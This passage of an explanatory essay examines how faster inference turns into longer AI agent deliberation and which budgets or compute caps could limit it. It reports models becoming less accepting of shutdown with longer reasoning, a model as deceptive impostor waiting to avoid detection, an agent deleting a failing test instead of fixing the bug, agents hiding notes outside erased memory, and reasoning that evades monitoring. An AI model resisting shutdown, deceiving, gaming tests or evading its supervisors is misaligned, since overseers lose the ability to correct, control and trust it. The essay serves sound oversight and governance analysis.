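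Gema and colleagues found a change in the other direction when they asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 percent, and for R1 it hardly changed. These were multiple-choice questions about attitudes, so they don't show what any of the models would do if someone actually tried to switch it off. Most of their other safety tests showed no clear trend.

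More cautious behaviour isn't necessarily safer. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had models play a game in which an impostor tries to kill crew members without being identified while they complete their missions. When GPT-5-mini played the impostor at high reasoning effort, its share of wins fell from 58 to 21 percent over 24 matches. Its plans repeatedly put off an attack until there would be no witnesses, which gave the crew time to finish. The extra reasoning made the model more careful to avoid getting caught but no less willing to attack. With a longer deadline, the same patience might have made it more dangerous.

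Since the direction of the change varies by model and task, a safety test at one effort level is weak evidence of behaviour at another. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths. In a turn-based setting, moving an unchanged model to faster chips doesn't alter its choices, so the old test results still apply. A company that also raises the effort level needs to run the test again.

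## How agents turn speed into deliberation, and which budgets prevent it

A chess program with its search depth fixed at six searches to that depth however fast the computer is. AI agents on long jobs seldom have such a fixed limit. An agent runs in a loop in which the model reads the record of the job so far, writes some text, perhaps runs a command, and adds the result to the record. If the job is due at five o'clock, a faster machine lets the agent go round the loop more times before then, and it can spend the extra rounds checking and improving its plan. The speedup then becomes deliberation, even though nobody changed the program or raised the effort level.

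### Tokens, actions and plans

A language model does a limited amount of work per token, so it needs to write out its reasoning for longer calculations. More training doesn't remove this limit. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* points out that even with more training, some sums would involve numbers too long for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to handle in one step. Thinking longer therefore means applying the same rule for choosing a token more times, with more text to work from each time.

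Whether longer thinking changes the policy depends on what counts as a choice. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test. After 500 tokens of reasoning it would delete the test, and after 5,000 it would find the bug. The agent chooses tokens by the same rule in both cases, but it takes a different action.

A faster machine can also change the outcome of a task without changing how the agent chooses actions. Suppose an agent spends 500 tokens on each repair and tries one after another until an hour is up. It has time for ten attempts on a slow machine and 25 on a faster one. If the fifteenth attempt is the first that works, the agent succeeds only on the faster machine.

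| What changes | Rule for choosing a token | Action in a given situation | Course of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster machine, and the world waits | Same | Same | Same, but sooner |
| Faster machine, fixed deadline, same tokens per action | Same | Same | Can change, because the agent acts more often |
| More tokens before each action | Same | Can change | Can change |
| A different or retrained model | Changes | Can change | Can change |

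A policy picks actions, so it belongs in the third column. A model that thinks longer still chooses tokens the same way, but it is a different policy because it chooses actions differently. Safety tests usually record actions and outcomes, so a company can't assume that the results still hold just because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its choice of tokens, are the same.

### Spare time and memory

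Schneider and colleagues point out that a real-time setting in effect becomes turn-based if the agent has enough time between changes. Once the agent is that fast, more speed only gives it spare time.

Whether the agent can use this time depends on its memory. Let *o* be the latest observation and *m*₀ the agent's notes when it arrives. On each pass through the loop, the program *g* reads the observation and the current notes and writes new ones. After *n* passes, the rule *π* picks an action:

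*m*ⱼ₊₁ = *g*(*o*, *m*ⱼ), and the action is *π*(*o*, *m*ₙ)

A faster machine increases *n*, the number of passes the program makes before the world changes, which can change the action even if *g* and *π* stay the same. But if the program erases its notes after every pass, each pass starts again from *m*₀, and the action is *π*(*o*, *g*(*o*, *m*₀)) at any speed. If these passes involve chance, repeating them amounts to running several copies, with the same gains and limits.

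For example, suppose a good plan takes 12 reasoning steps done in order, the agent completes three steps in each five-second pass, and the world changes every ten seconds. At normal speed, the agent completes two passes, or six steps, before the world changes. At double speed, it completes four passes and finishes the plan in time. Without notes to carry its work from one pass to the next, it never gets past the third step, even on a machine a thousand times as fast.

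An agent can also carry its reasoning over from one interval to the next, as the planning agent in Wen and colleagues' games did. This lets it finish a long plan on a slow machine, but it may be working from an old observation. Schneider and colleagues measured the effect of this risk in Snake by training one agent whose record left out everything that happened while it was thinking and another whose record included it. When the game moved every 200 tokens, the average reward was 0.56 for the first agent and 0.94 for the second. When it moved every 50, the rewards were 0.55 and 0.60, perhaps because the second agent had too little time to use the extra information.

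Deliberation can also produce something that acts quickly later. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues had R1 write a short program that then chose the moves in the game. This helped in the road-crossing game, where a simple algorithm works well, but in the other two games R1 did better by planning the moves itself. Similarly, Jev, a quick system, benefited during video games from instructions that Sol had written between games.

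An agent can store information outside its memory, so erasing that memory may not stop it from building on its earlier thinking. A coding agent that loses its notes can still leave comments in the files it edits and read them on the next pass, and an office assistant could send itself an email. To prevent this, a company would have to control everything the agent can both write to and read from. Even then, the agent could think for a long time within a single decision unless something limited that too.

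### One hour at two speeds

Suppose a company gives an agent one hour per task. If the model produces 70 tokens per second, the agent can use up to 70 × 3,600 = 252,000 tokens. If the company switches to a service 2.5 times as fast, the largest gain Anthropic advertises for fast mode, the agent can use up to 630,000 tokens in the same hour, so it can do more thinking before time runs out.

With a limit of 252,000 tokens instead, the faster agent would have to stop after 24 minutes, having done no more thinking than before. To get the same result with a time limit, the company would have to cut the limit from an hour to 24 minutes and adjust it again whenever the hardware changed.

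Extra speed helps less when the agent has to wait for tools. If it waits ten seconds for a test or a web page after every 1,000 tokens, the hour allows about 148,000 tokens at the lower speed and 229,000 at the higher one. The faster agent then gets about 1.5 times as many tokens, instead of 2.5 times as many without the waits.

The difference is greater on longer jobs and faster services. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models could complete much longer tasks when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. A 20-hour time limit allows about 5 million tokens at 70 per second, and 54 million at the 750 per second of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. A company that relied on the time limit could therefore move from near the bottom of AISI's range to above the top just by switching services.

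### What each budget holds down

A budget can limit how fast a system runs, how many copies of it run, or how much it deliberates before each action. Most limit only one of these, and some limit a combination of them without specifying how the system divides it.

| Limit on | Speed | Number of copies | Deliberation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per task | No | No | Only while the hardware stays the same |
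| Tokens per decision | No | No | Yes, for a given model |
| Total operations | No | Jointly with deliberation | Jointly with the number of copies |
| Actions per minute | Limits acting, not thinking | Only if the copies share the limit | No, and may increase it |
| Copies | No | Yes | No |
| Money | Only by making speed cost more | Jointly with deliberation | Jointly with the number of copies |

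A tighter token limit can make an agent perform much worse. Schneider and colleagues forced Frogger agents to act when they reached a token limit. On an unfamiliar task, the agents won 97.2 percent of games with a limit of 400 tokens, but only 27.8 percent with a limit of 200.

A limit on tokens doesn't carry over well from one model to another, since a larger model does more computation per token and a better one may need fewer tokens for the same problem. Token counts can also understate how much thinking a model does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems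 that earlier models solved this way would take such a student about six minutes.

These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how much computation the models did. But they suggest that a limit of, say, 1,000 tokens permits much harder reasoning in 2026 than it did for earlier models. The limit still works for an unchanged model, because the computation per token remains bounded.

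Counting *operations*, the individual calculations a chip performs, avoids part of this problem because the count includes unwritten reasoning and the work done by a larger model's extra parameters. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations for 252,000 tokens. But a total for a whole job doesn't determine how the agent divides it. The same total could cover one long attempt or ten short ones, and a faster machine would use it up sooner.

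A limit on *actions* caps *r*, the rate of acting in the formula for the number of wrong actions a system takes before people stop it, however fast the hardware is. If a system may take one action per minute and people need ten minutes to stop it, it can take about ten wrong actions. But it can keep thinking between actions, and faster hardware lets it think more. At 70 tokens per second it can generate 4,200 tokens before each action, and at 750 it can generate 45,000. A limit on actions alone can therefore turn speed into deliberation. So can any rule that makes the system wait for approval, or a trading halt if a program keeps computing while the market is closed. The extra thinking may prevent mistakes, but it also gives a system that is looking for a way around its supervisors more opportunity to find one.

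A limit on the number of copies doesn't restrict how fast each copy runs or how long it thinks. A company licensed to run ten copies could match a hundred by making each ten times as fast, as long as the work consists of separate attempts. The limit also doesn't restrict the choice of model, so a copy of one model counts the same as a copy of another that uses far more computing power.

*Money* limits everything a customer has to pay for, but a given sum buys more each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that accuracy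 for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest, about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score. Two years later, it falls less than fivefold a year.

o3 and Luna are different models, so this doesn't mean that the same policy became hundreds of times cheaper to run. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices to separate price cuts on existing models from improvements in the models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 52 percent, so better models account for most of the decline. Epoch's estimate is much higher, equivalent to 92 percent a year, partly because Epoch tracks the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu's adjusted figure also depends on which benchmarks are used, and excluding those that may have leaked into training data changes it a great deal.

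The amount a fixed budget can buy therefore grows slowly for a customer who keeps the same model and quickly for one who always buys the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Buyers in effect spent the savings on more deliberation. Other buyers could spend them on running more agents. Epoch AI's upper estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist, nearly 2 billion (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), assumes that they run on cheap models.

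Limiting both time and money can keep the number of tokens nearly equal at the two speeds, which neither limit does alone. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5, the 252,000 tokens of the one-hour example cost about $5 at standard speed, and 630,000 tokens in fast mode cost about $25. Adding a $10 limit to the one-hour limit would restrict fast mode to 250,000 tokens, almost exactly as many as the standard service produces in the hour. A price change could make the totals diverge again.

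### Proposals to cap computing speed

Laws that regulate AI by the amount of computation have so far applied mainly to training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes that use training thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computation a finished model does when people use it. A model just below a threshold can therefore gain capability from longer deliberation without crossing it. In the paper's example, a capability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

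In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this a major challenge to compute thresholds. He adds that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computation might not be able to use most of it, because performance would level off first. But companies are quickly finding ways to use more computation before performance levels off. Ord suggests that a law might keep a high threshold for all models and add a lower one, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long deliberation.

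In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of superintelligence and of autonomous AI that matches people across the board. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes hard caps on both total computation and its rate. No more than 10²⁷ operations could go into any output of an AI model, including the operations used to train the model, and no system could use more than 10²⁰ operations per second to produce its outputs. Companies would have to report systems above a hundredth of either cap.

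In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, an output's total computation includes every earlier computation that could have affected it, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. If an agent builds on its own notes, the computation behind the notes counts too. The rate is the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time since the last one. If an output draws on a thousand subagents, all of their work counts.

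Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. AI chips can hold secret cryptographic keys, and their makers could design them to connect only with approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster. A chip could also require a new licence after a certain amount of computation, so a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the licence. Aguirre also lists a possible "speed limit" on how fast a model can run, set by a regulator. Under the proposal, the United States would first set such rules for its own companies and chipmakers, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries. An international agency could later raise or lower the caps.

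Few other proposals limit speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set numerical thresholds, but only Aguirre's and one by Miotti would prohibit computation above a certain rate. Miotti's limit, 10¹⁹ operations per second, is a tenth of Aguirre's.

A cap of 10²⁰ operations per second would do little to slow down a single copy of a language model. A model with 100 billion active parameters running at 1,000 tokens per second uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the cap would allow about 500,000 such copies to work together. Karnofsky assumes that each copy of a human-level system needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. On that assumption, the cap would allow a million copies at ordinary speed or, if hardware allowed it, one copy a million times as fast, which is the speed of Vinge's prisoner. The cap limits speed multiplied by the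 number of copies working together, and separate groups of copies that share only their training would each have their own allowance.

The cap on total operations is just as loose for a single copy. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could run at the full permitted rate for about 104 days before one continuous line of work reached the cap of 10²⁷. A single copy at 1,000 tokens per second could continue for more than 100,000 years. These limits fit Aguirre's aim of stopping runaway growth in enormous systems, but preventing an agent from thinking too long or acting too fast for its supervisors would require much lower ones.

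Better algorithms will also weaken any fixed cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that needs 10²⁷ operations would need a tenth as many after about two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher rate. Regulators could lower the cap to keep up, but the rules would then cover more and smaller clusters. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable. Aguirre concedes that computation may eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure, and also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

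Caps might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them, but probably not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated what share of past innovations developers could have made under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically.

The problem seems to have already arrived. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with no more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of Aguirre's cap, and many of them with considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on checking computation. A reply on the same page points out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

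Some critics reject fixed compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's judgement that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One alternative is to measure the model instead of the computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Such a limit wouldn't loosen when training became more efficient. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve problems, how fast a company runs the finished model, or how long it lets the model think.

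A direct limit on speed would have to apply to each running instance. If a regulator held every instance to 70 tokens per second, each could write at most 252,000 tokens in an hour on any hardware, and supervisors would know how much it could write before they stopped it. The limit would also slow the software that defends against attacks, and it would only bind companies that used controlled chips. A company that wanted more deliberation could still let the agent run for a second hour.
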